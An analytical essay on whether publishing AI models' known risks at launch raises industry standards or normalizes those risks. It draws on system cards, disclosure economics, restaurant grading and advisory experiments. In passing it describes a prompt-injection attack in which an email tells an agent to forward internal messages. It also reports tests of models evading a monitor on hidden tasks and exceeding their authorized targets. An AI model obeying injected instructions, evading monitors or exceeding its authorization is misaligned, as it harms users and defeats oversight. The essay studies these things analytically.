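# Whether publishing known risks at launch raises safety standards or makes the risks seem acceptable

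## What firms publish at launch and what would count as a change in norms

When they release a product, companies in several industries also publish the dangers they know about and have not removed. Drug makers list side effects on the label, software makers publish security notices, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in safety tests and what could still go wrong with it. Some people expect these disclosures to raise standards, because once one firm has named a danger and shown how to test for it, customers and regulators can ask every other firm to do the same. Others expect them to make the dangers seem acceptable, because people start to see a risk as normal when everyone has read about it and the product was sold anyway.

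A *launch disclosure* is a firm's public statement, made when it releases a product, of risks it knows about and has not removed. The term excludes flaws the firm fixed before release and dangers it discovered afterward.

### One page of a system card

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organizations. One page of the *System Card* (2026) covers the risk that the model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon, with catastrophic results. Anthropic calls this capability CB-1.

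The test results appear a few pages later. Specialists tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped. The biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. In automated tests of narrower tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real-world success and plans to drop it. Several of the scores come from an earlier version without the usual safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do.

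Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and chose to treat it as if it did. The safeguards are classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls on who gets an exemption from them, a bounty for people who find weaknesses, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards), and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's reason for releasing the model is that it believes the catastrophic risk with these measures in place is "low, but still not negligible."

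Anthropic covers that last step briefly. It does not weigh any benefit against the remaining risk on that page, and it refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), a separate August document covering all its models together, for the argument behind the word "low". In the November launch post for the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said more plainly that it can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards against misuse.

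Cards also include unfavorable results. Anthropic reported in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that, with production safeguards off, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model in the comparison. But the firm can edit what the card says even when outsiders do the testing. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, contributed a summary to the same card and said that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR added that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

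### From model cards to system cards

The form began much smaller, with a proposal by Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested that developers attach a standard record to each machine-learning model, so that buyers, policy makers and other developers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Their card had nine headings, from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats (*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, 2024). *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended length as "a page or two" and the two worked examples as a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. The worry was that a model might work worse for some groups of people than for others, and it did not extend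 to weapons.

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports that Meta introduced system cards in February 2022. Meta argued that a product usually combines several models and that a card for each one does not explain what the whole product does. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) records that by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were also publishing system cards, while Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes" and Google kept to model cards. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use *system card* for something closer to a safety file, the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. The dispute over candor concerns system cards in this second sense.

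These files have grown. The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages and has a chapter on the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, covers topics including jailbreaks, mental health, deception of users and whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out as a set of linked web pages with a change log, so the text published at launch is no longer always fixed.

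Publishing known risks at launch is less voluntary than it was. In 2024 NTIA described developers as releasing such documents by choice, with contents that varied so much that readers could hardly compare them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ties its tests to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Some disclosures that look like candor in 2026 are therefore made to meet legal duties, and a rival that publishes the same things may be responding to the law rather than to the first firm's example.

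### Four kinds of disclosure

In public debate about risk disclosure, people often conflate statements made by different parties at different times. Statements about *prompt injection* are a good example. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and forwards the messages.

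Anthropic made a launch disclosure when it reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that persistent attackers got through more than half the time. About two weeks before that launch, an outside security firm, PromptArmor, had published a flaw, showing that an injection could make Claude send out a user's private data, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The weakness was the same, but PromptArmor chose when and how to describe it, and Anthropic had to answer for a working attack rather than a reported success rate.

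An *incident disclosure* is a firm's public statement that something went wrong, and it can influence the next launch. Anthropic cited recent incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests when it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and the new model in 0%.

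The remaining kind is a warning that a regulator imposes later, such as a boxed warning, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most prominent warning on drug labels. The regulator decides that the public must be told of the danger, whatever the firm prefers.

Readers draw different conclusions about a risk depending on who discloses it. A firm that volunteers a risk may seem honest, or confident that the risk is tolerable. A regulator's late warning suggests that someone has seen harm. An outsider's report of a software flaw usually comes with pressure to fix it, which works only if a fix exists. One may not exist for prompt injection, which OpenAI has conceded may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

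This matters because most of the good evidence is not about launch disclosure. Research on drug warnings mainly covers warnings the FDA imposed on medicines already in use. Studies of how fast software makers repair their products cover flaws that outsiders found. Experiments on how people read warnings vary the wording and the list of harms, so they are relevant to all four kinds, but their conditions differ from those of a real launch. Only the record of AI developers concerns launch disclosures directly, and it is short. Evidence on regulators and AI mixes launch disclosures with incidents, so it is hard to tell which of the two led anyone to act.

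### Norm shift and normalization

A *norm shift* is a lasting rise in the precautions, disclosures or release conditions that users, rivals or regulators expect. To observe one, a researcher needs to know what an audience demanded before the disclosure and some time afterwards, preferably with a comparison group that the disclosure did not reach. The rise has to last because a developer that publishes details about one model may disclose less about the next. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, down to the 4.5% that came from the code-hosting site GitHub. For Llama 2, as NTIA noted, Meta wrote only of a new mix of publicly available data.

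A card's length is also a poor measure of whether norms have changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews the major cards on his blog, remarked that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. If he skips those pages, few customers will change their demands because of them.

*Normalization* is growing acceptance of a known risk without a matching fall in the risk or rise in safeguards. People should worry less about a risk that has fallen, so a researcher trying to show normalization has to measure the risk as well as people's concern about it. The risk has to be measured the same way over time, and AI developers tend to change their measures.

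Launch figures can mislead when the test changes between launches, as Anthropic's prompt injection results show. When Claude Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's later Fable 5.1 card reported 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, on a version of the test with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Someone who compared the two launch figures would conclude that the risk had halved, but on the same version of the test it had fallen by almost four-fifths. With slightly different figures, the same mistake could make real progress look like normalization, or hide normalization that had occurred.

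Disclosure may also have *no effect*, because nobody reads it or because its readers already knew the risks. Or it may cause *overreaction*, where people take precautions that do more harm than they prevent, as when a patient stops taking a drug that was keeping them alive. The table lists what an observer should find in each case.

| Audience | If disclosure raises standards | If it normalizes the risk | If it has no effect | If it causes overreaction |
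|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | They take more care, or move to products with stronger safeguards | They take less care as the warning becomes familiar | They behave as before | They give up a product that does them more good than harm |
| Rivals | They add the test or safeguard, or delay a release until they can | They release products with the same risk and point to the first firm as precedent | They publish and release what they had planned anyway | They hold back useful products over a small or well-controlled risk |
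| Regulators | They make the test or safeguard a condition for every firm | They accept publication in place of a safeguard they would otherwise have required | They neither ask for more nor settle for less | They restrict the product at a cost greater than the harm |

Normalization is easy to confuse with no effect, because users seem unconcerned in both cases. If users already ignored a risk before the disclosure, their ignoring it afterwards does not show that the disclosure taught them to accept it. Some measures, such as download counts, cannot distinguish normalization from higher standards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. Extra downloads could come from users who reward good documentation or from users whom it reassured about the risks.

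Users may also fail to take precautions because they cannot recognize an attack, in which case their inaction is little evidence of what they find acceptable. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to telling non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions by Anthropic's Cowork tool, VentureBeat reported.

The two outcomes can also occur together. Every AI developer might come to publish a thorough card while tolerating more danger than before. Disclosure norms would have shifted and the risk would have been normalized, but anyone who counted only cards would miss the normalization.

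### When accepting a risk is reasonable

Normalization is a change over time in which people become more accepting of a risk without having stronger reasons to accept it. It sets in when people apply an old justification to a larger danger, or stop asking for a justification. A risk that people accept openly, for reasons they can state and others can check, is not yet normalized. For example, surgeons operate with patients' informed consent, knowing that some will die under anesthesia, and nobody thinks this means medical standards have slipped.

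A useful test is whether the firm has said what would change its mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found the newest Anthropic card weak on this point. He agreed that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what kind of score would have triggered it. "The frog continues to boil," he wrote of the modest rise in results, and he doubted that Anthropic's method would catch the decisive step in advance. His complaint could be right even if each release was reasonable.

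Releasing a model with a worse risk rating suggests growing acceptance of the risk, but whether it is normalization depends on what happened to the safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity (TechSpot, *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Changes in safeguards can be hard to judge even with detailed figures. Anthropic, for example, tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped notice in 15% of attempts. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 escaped notice in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting and 22% when it did not. The monitoring kept pace with the model by the first of these figures but fell behind by the second. Anthropic judged that the new model was not significantly better at undermining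 oversight.

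## The case that publishing risks raises standards, and the conditions it needs

Some AI developers hope candor will start what they call a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) used the phrase in a February post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to describe a market in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards once a model passed certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic hoped that other developers would write similar policies, and that these would grow into industry standards or laws.

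Strictly speaking, a policy like this is not a launch disclosure, because the company writes it before it knows what its next model can do. The system card comes later and reports whether the model got that far. But the argument for publishing either one is the same, and it needs four premises:

1. Disclosure gives outsiders evidence about a risk that they could not easily gather themselves.
2. Once some firms disclose, silence looks bad.
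3. Firms reduce risks that they have to publish.
4. Rivals follow, because customers or governments now expect the same of them.

Of these points, developers make the one about evidence most directly. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that published safety frameworks will "enable researchers, governments, and the public to stay informed". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He favored having developers disclose their tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could use that evidence to write narrower rules.

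The idea that publishing a risk pushes a firm to reduce it is called a "forcing function". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, lists it first among the original goals of responsible scaling policies. If a company has declared a model unsafe without certain protections, it has an urgent reason to build them. Anthropic reports that this worked in its own case. It developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons, and put the standard into force in May 2025. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, though the timing alone doesn't show that they copied it.

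These developers have less to say about why silence should look bad. For that part of the case one has to go to economics.

### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Economists call it *unraveling*, the prediction that all firms disclose because buyers assume the worst about any firm that doesn't.

Suppose ten sellers offer products that differ only in risk, from level 1 (safest) to level 10. Buyers would pay $200 for a product with no risk and $10 less for each level. Every seller knows its level and can prove it at no cost or keep quiet. Buyers cannot tell the quiet sellers apart, so they pay each of them the price for the quiet group's average risk.

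If nobody discloses, the average level is 5.5 and every product sells for $145. The seller at level 1 could get $190 by proving its level, and even the seller at level 5 could get $150, so the five safest sellers disclose. The average level among the remaining sellers, at levels 6 to 10, is 8, so the price of their products drops to $120. The sellers at levels 6 and 7 would now get more by disclosing, and the process repeats with those who are left.

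| Sellers still silent | Their average risk | Price of a silent product | Sellers who now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 10 | 5.5 | $145 | Levels 1 to 5 |
| Levels 6 to 10 | 8 | $120 | Levels 6 and 7 |
| Levels 8 to 10 | 9 | $110 | Level 8 |
| Levels 9 and 10 | 9.5 | $105 | Level 9 |
| Level 10 | 10 | $100 | None |

Eventually only the most dangerous seller, a 10, stays silent, so everyone can infer its risk. Buyers who foresee this treat any silent seller as a 10 from the start, so every seller below 10 discloses at once.

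Disclosure has not made any product safer, but it has increased the reward for improving. While everyone was silent, a seller that reduced its product's risk from level 8 to level 5 still received $145, because buyers could not see the difference. Once everyone discloses, the same improvement earns the seller $30 more per sale. Unraveling therefore supports the premise that firms reduce risks they publish, provided the improvement costs less than buyers will pay for it.

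The result is also fragile, because the cost of proving a risk level can stop disclosure partway. Suppose proof costs a seller $12 per sale. The sellers at levels 1 to 4 still disclose, then those at 5 and 6, then the one at 7. The seller at level 8 stays quiet because it would keep $108 after paying for proof, but can get $110 by staying quiet alongside levels 9 and 10. Buyers therefore can't tell the three most dangerous products apart. Proof costs money for AI too, since serious tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons need specialists and sometimes a working laboratory.

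Sellers also have options besides offering proof or staying silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review research showing that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make products hard to compare. They expect the same from AI suppliers, who can advertise the benchmarks a system does well on and say little about its limitations. A firm that publishes 50 test results but omits the worst one will not appear to be withholding anything.

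### Buyers who trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested unraveling in the laboratory. One participant had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to act with or without it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Silence should have made the other players very suspicious, but many were not suspicious enough. How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to act. Those expectations were right on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible strategy against these players.

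In the extreme case for the ten sellers, buyers never grow more suspicious and keep paying $145 for a product whose seller discloses nothing. The five safest sellers disclose, and the rest have no reason to. If the seller at level 6 discloses anyway, it gets $140, which is $5 less than it would get by staying silent. A silent rival at level 10 still gets $145 for a far more dangerous product, and any customer who switches to that rival ends up worse off.

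An AI developer that publishes a long account of its model's dangers may be in this position if its competitors publish little. Disclosure helps the developer when the risk is lower than customers would have guessed had it said nothing. When the risk is higher, disclosure hurts the developer, and it has to rely on someone other than trusting customers, such as a regulator or a large corporate buyer, to notice what its competitors left out.

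Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust in players who did not get repeated feedback. A company whose AI agents are repeatedly compromised by prompt injection will learn, perhaps quickly, that its supplier's silence about the problem was a bad sign. But customers don't get repeated feedback about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Unraveling is therefore more believable for everyday failures than for the catastrophic ones that developers most often cite as the reason for disclosure. A summary of the laboratory work, published on VoxEU, a site where economists write about research, concluded that policymakers should "help customers to understand the sound of silence". For AI, that could mean publishing a list of the standard tests each developer has not reported.

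Too much suspicion can mislead buyers as well. In October 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began letting restaurants choose whether to receive a letter grade for hygiene. Inspectors arrived unannounced and asked the manager to choose at the start of the visit. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues) found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a grade online. In general, restaurants with worse results disclosed less. But among restaurants whose results qualified for an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones. After considering other explanations, Bederson, Jin and colleagues settled on countersignaling, in which a restaurant shows confidence by not trying to prove its quality. A diner who assumed that ungraded restaurants were dirty would have avoided some of the cleanest in the county.

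The experiment by Erlei and colleagues is closer to AI, though it tests users rather than sellers. Over ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems, others saw an accuracy score, and a third group had full information because they also saw a score for the quality of each system's data. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid poor systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. People with full information avoided them too, but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned around 20% less than they could have by delegating everything. The results suggest that a short, incomplete disclosure can be very useful, and that a complete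 one does not ensure that people use a good product as much as they should. The experiment does not show whether sellers would have volunteered either score, because the researchers decided what to reveal.

### Whether producers improve what they have to publish

For years the best evidence that disclosure changes firms came from restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results on a standard card, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Restaurants were already being inspected, but customers had not seen the results.

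In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined records of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had become cleaner, because the fall was too large to come only from diners moving to cleaner restaurants.

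Jin and Leslie could also compare voluntary with mandatory disclosure, because some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there got the same official card but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities. Unraveling predicts this, since under its assumptions a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. But they warned that these restaurants may have expected the rule to reach them soon, and most of the cities did adopt it within a year.

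The hospital result did not hold up when *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California only from 1995 onward, so it captured the end of an epidemic.

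The method is worth spelling out, because the dispute turns on it. The effect of the cards is supposed to be

The estimate is how much more foodborne admissions changed in Los Angeles than elsewhere, minus how much more other digestive admissions changed in Los Angeles than elsewhere.

The second bracket removes anything that affected digestive admissions in general. Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California, where no county introduced grading in those years, as "elsewhere". Foodborne admissions had fallen by about 17% both there and in Los Angeles, and other digestive admissions had risen by 8 or 9% in both places, so the estimated effect was close to zero. The 2003 analysis had left out a term, which meant assuming that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied that model to Southern California counties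 that had not changed their grading policies, it produced an equally large apparent benefit.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original finding but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles, though pronounced when compared with central and northern California, is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The result could still hold if the cards made restaurants cleaner across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged that explanation in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness...?* The earlier article had already tested for regional spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The critics seem to have the stronger argument.

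Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and they said they had no evidence against them. But the interpretation of the scores depends partly on the hospital finding. Jin and Leslie knew that scores could rise because inspectors had become more generous once a grade affected a restaurant's income, and they used the fall in hospital admissions to argue against this explanation. Without that fall, the higher scores are harder to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, and it cites Ho's finding of grade inflation in San Diego. The evidence is still fairly solid that customers responded to the cards, which gave restaurants a financial reason to score well, but it is doubtful that fewer people got sick as a result.

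Food labels can affect both customers and manufacturers. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier products tend to use them and makers of less healthy ones often do not, according to the research that Erlei and colleagues review. Mandatory labels make the bad attributes visible, and demand shifts. Manufacturers may also change the food, as many did when they removed artificial trans fat. A new recipe reaches everyone who buys the product, including people who never read the label. Similarly, a safeguard that a developer adds to avoid publishing a bad number protects users who never open the system card.

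Trans fat was an unusually favorable case for disclosure because manufacturers had substitutes for it. A developer with poor results on prompt injection tests has no comparable substitute to switch to.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that examples like these are exceptions. In 2011 they called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote. They argued that lawmakers like it because it is cheap and nearly everyone can agree to it. It fails, they said, because people do not read the disclosures, do not understand the ones they read, and receive more than they could attend to even if they wanted to, a number that simplifying each form does not reduce.

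Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already set out the main answer in 2007. They agreed that disclosure often fails, but argued that it works when people get the information while making a choice, in a form they can use, and choose differently because of it. The firm must then notice the change and improve its product. A letter grade in a restaurant window fits this account well because diners see it before deciding where to eat, whereas a leaflet that arrives after the purchase comes too late to affect the choice.

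Both sides of the disclosure debate relied on the evidence from Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues point out that Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure based on that evidence alone. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider at one point treated the grades as a success for simplification, although by 2014 they were questioning the "sensational" drop in illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

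The other evidence in their review is mixed. Nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Grades given to schools affected house prices at first, but the effect later weakened. According to one analysis, report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected their patients. A surgeon's published death rate can fall because the surgeon has improved or because the sickest patients no longer get an operation.

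On this record, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about the ordinary reader, and a system card of more than 200 pages would not change their minds. Their argument is weaker against a document written largely for specialists. A few competent readers may be enough if one of them advises a bank on which model to buy or works for an agency that can delay a release. So the second half of the 2007 answer, the firm noticing, is the useful part. It requires someone who understands the card to be able to impose a consequence on the developer, such as a lost sale or a delayed release.

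### What has to be true for candor to raise standards

The race to the top is therefore a prediction that depends on certain conditions. Anthropic's account of where its policy fell short helps identify them, and it is more useful than most outside criticism because the company had a strong incentive to report success.

1. Someone outside the firm can check the disclosure. The sellers in the unraveling story *prove* their risk level, whereas an AI developer mostly reports its own. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute welcomed the company's new Risk Reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic now requires outside review of these reports in certain circumstances, though in February it judged that its current models did not yet call for it.

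2. The evidence is clear enough to persuade someone who would rather not act. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would help it convince other companies and governments. Instead its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, while the tests were too weak to show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

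3. The published number follows the harm. Hospitals can choose their patients, inspectors can grade generously, and a developer can choose its tests.

4. Readers notice when a firm has left something out. Los Angeles made this easy with one card in one format. AI developers change their tests from one launch to the next, so a missing result is hard to spot.

5. Somebody who reads the disclosure can act on it, and the firm feels the consequences.

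6. A single firm can afford the improvement. Anthropic could pay for its safeguards against less sophisticated makers of chemical and biological weapons. Protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments is another matter. The research organization RAND, which Anthropic quotes, calls that level of security "currently not possible" and expects that it will need help from the national security community. No amount of customer pressure produces a safeguard that no company can build alone.

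Anthropic rewrote its policy because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Version 3 separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises to publish the gaps between the two. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. It hoped that rivals would copy the new reports, but worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

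By June 2026 Amodei had stopped relying on publication. He wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" and proposed a system modeled on aviation, with mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk and a government power to block releases. This could be read as the plan working, since he describes transparency as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But he also concedes that the measures safety advocates had pursued until then, including transparency laws, were "not enough" and had only felt like all that was possible. Under his proposal, a company that kept quiet about its risks would have to take the same tests as one that published them, whether or not its customers had noticed the omission.

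## The case that publishing risks makes them seem acceptable

When one of the conditions for a race to the top is missing, publishing risks might not make a product any safer, because nobody acts on the information. Critics think publishing can also do harm. A firm that has warned people may take less care with them, or leave them to protect themselves. Its staff may get used to dangers they keep writing up. And when the danger is that a product is extremely capable, the warning may help sell it. People often treat these complaints as one, but some have much better evidence than others, and each needs its own answer.

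### Whether a warning makes the warner less careful

The best evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser earns more by misleading a client. The usual remedy is to make the adviser disclose the conflict, but this backfired in an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail.

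The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of the advisers with this conflict of interest, the researchers disclosed it in large bold type right under the suggestion.

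| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but by less than $2.50, and that change was not statistically significant. They made larger errors and earned less money, though the result for earnings was borderline.

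With disclosure, individual guesses scattered more widely and missed by more, even though the average guess in the table, $18.14, is almost exactly right. Participants tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice happened to push the average toward the truth. Cain and colleagues addressed this underestimation in a second study, in which 261 people estimated house prices and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did.

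Cain offers two explanations. One is *moral licensing*, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers overstate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. An AI developer could likewise put less effort into safeguards because customers know the risks, or oversell the product to offset the warning.

Other studies have not consistently found the licensing effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not think deception more acceptable after disclosing. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, so it reduced bias where people expected clients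 to come first and increased it where they expected self-interest.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, pooled 115 experiments on moral licensing in general. After correcting for publication bias, they found a moderate effect (about half a standard deviation) when other people were watching and none when nobody was. If that holds for companies, publishing a system card could have a licensing effect, because product launches are very public. But these experiments were on individuals, and a company that publishes a bad result also has to worry about lawyers, customers and journalists.

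Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favorable to disclosure made lying too easy to spot. In several of them, advisers knew the true value lay in a narrow range, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie, and clients could discover or punish the lie. In the coin-jar study, the range was wide and an adviser could always claim an honest mistake. AI developers look more like the coin-jar advisers in this respect, since nobody knows the true chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and a low estimate is hard to prove dishonest.

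The most important reply is that the coin-jar advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first reproduced the coin-jar result with a new task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and earned more if their clients guessed too high. They overstated the number by about 92 dots when they had to disclose this incentive and 29 when they did not. Sah and Loewenstein then let new advisers choose between earning $5 if the client guessed accurately and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. When clients would not learn of the choice, 63% of advisers took the conflicted deal. When advisers had to disclose it, only 33% did, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

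A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The conflicted deal was chosen by 39% of advisers who could not disclose, 16% of those who had to, and 24% of those who could choose whether to. Clients in the voluntary group also learned when an adviser had declined to disclose, which helps explain why advisers found staying silent unattractive. Buyers of AI products seldom get such a notice.

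For a product launch, these results suggest that disclosure works best when the firm can still remove the danger, or leave out the feature that creates it, before publishing. Once the firm treats the danger as a fixed fact about the technology, its situation is closer to the coin-jar experiment. Developers have some reason to present risks as fixed, because a risk that no one can remove needs only a warning. Cain and Banker think the most consequential harm of disclosure may be that people rely on it and stop trying to reduce the underlying problem.

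### How cigarette warnings became a legal defense

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* uses once-secret business records to examine what cigarette companies did next. Within days of the report, the companies were planning how to use warning labels as a defense in court, according to a summary by NAQC, an association of telephone services for people trying to quit smoking. Their lawyers discussed drafting a law that would keep other agencies from requiring their own warnings. In July 1965 Congress passed a law requiring one weak warning on each pack.

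Under the legal doctrine of *assumption of risk*, someone who understands a danger and chooses it anyway has a weaker claim, or none, against whoever created it. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, describe blaming the smoker as a cornerstone of the industry's defense, and say that the companies won nearly every case from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. Alan Morrison, a lawyer who had supported smokers in legal briefs, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the companies had "never paid out a penny" in damages. The labels can't explain all of these wins, since the companies were already winning before there were any labels.

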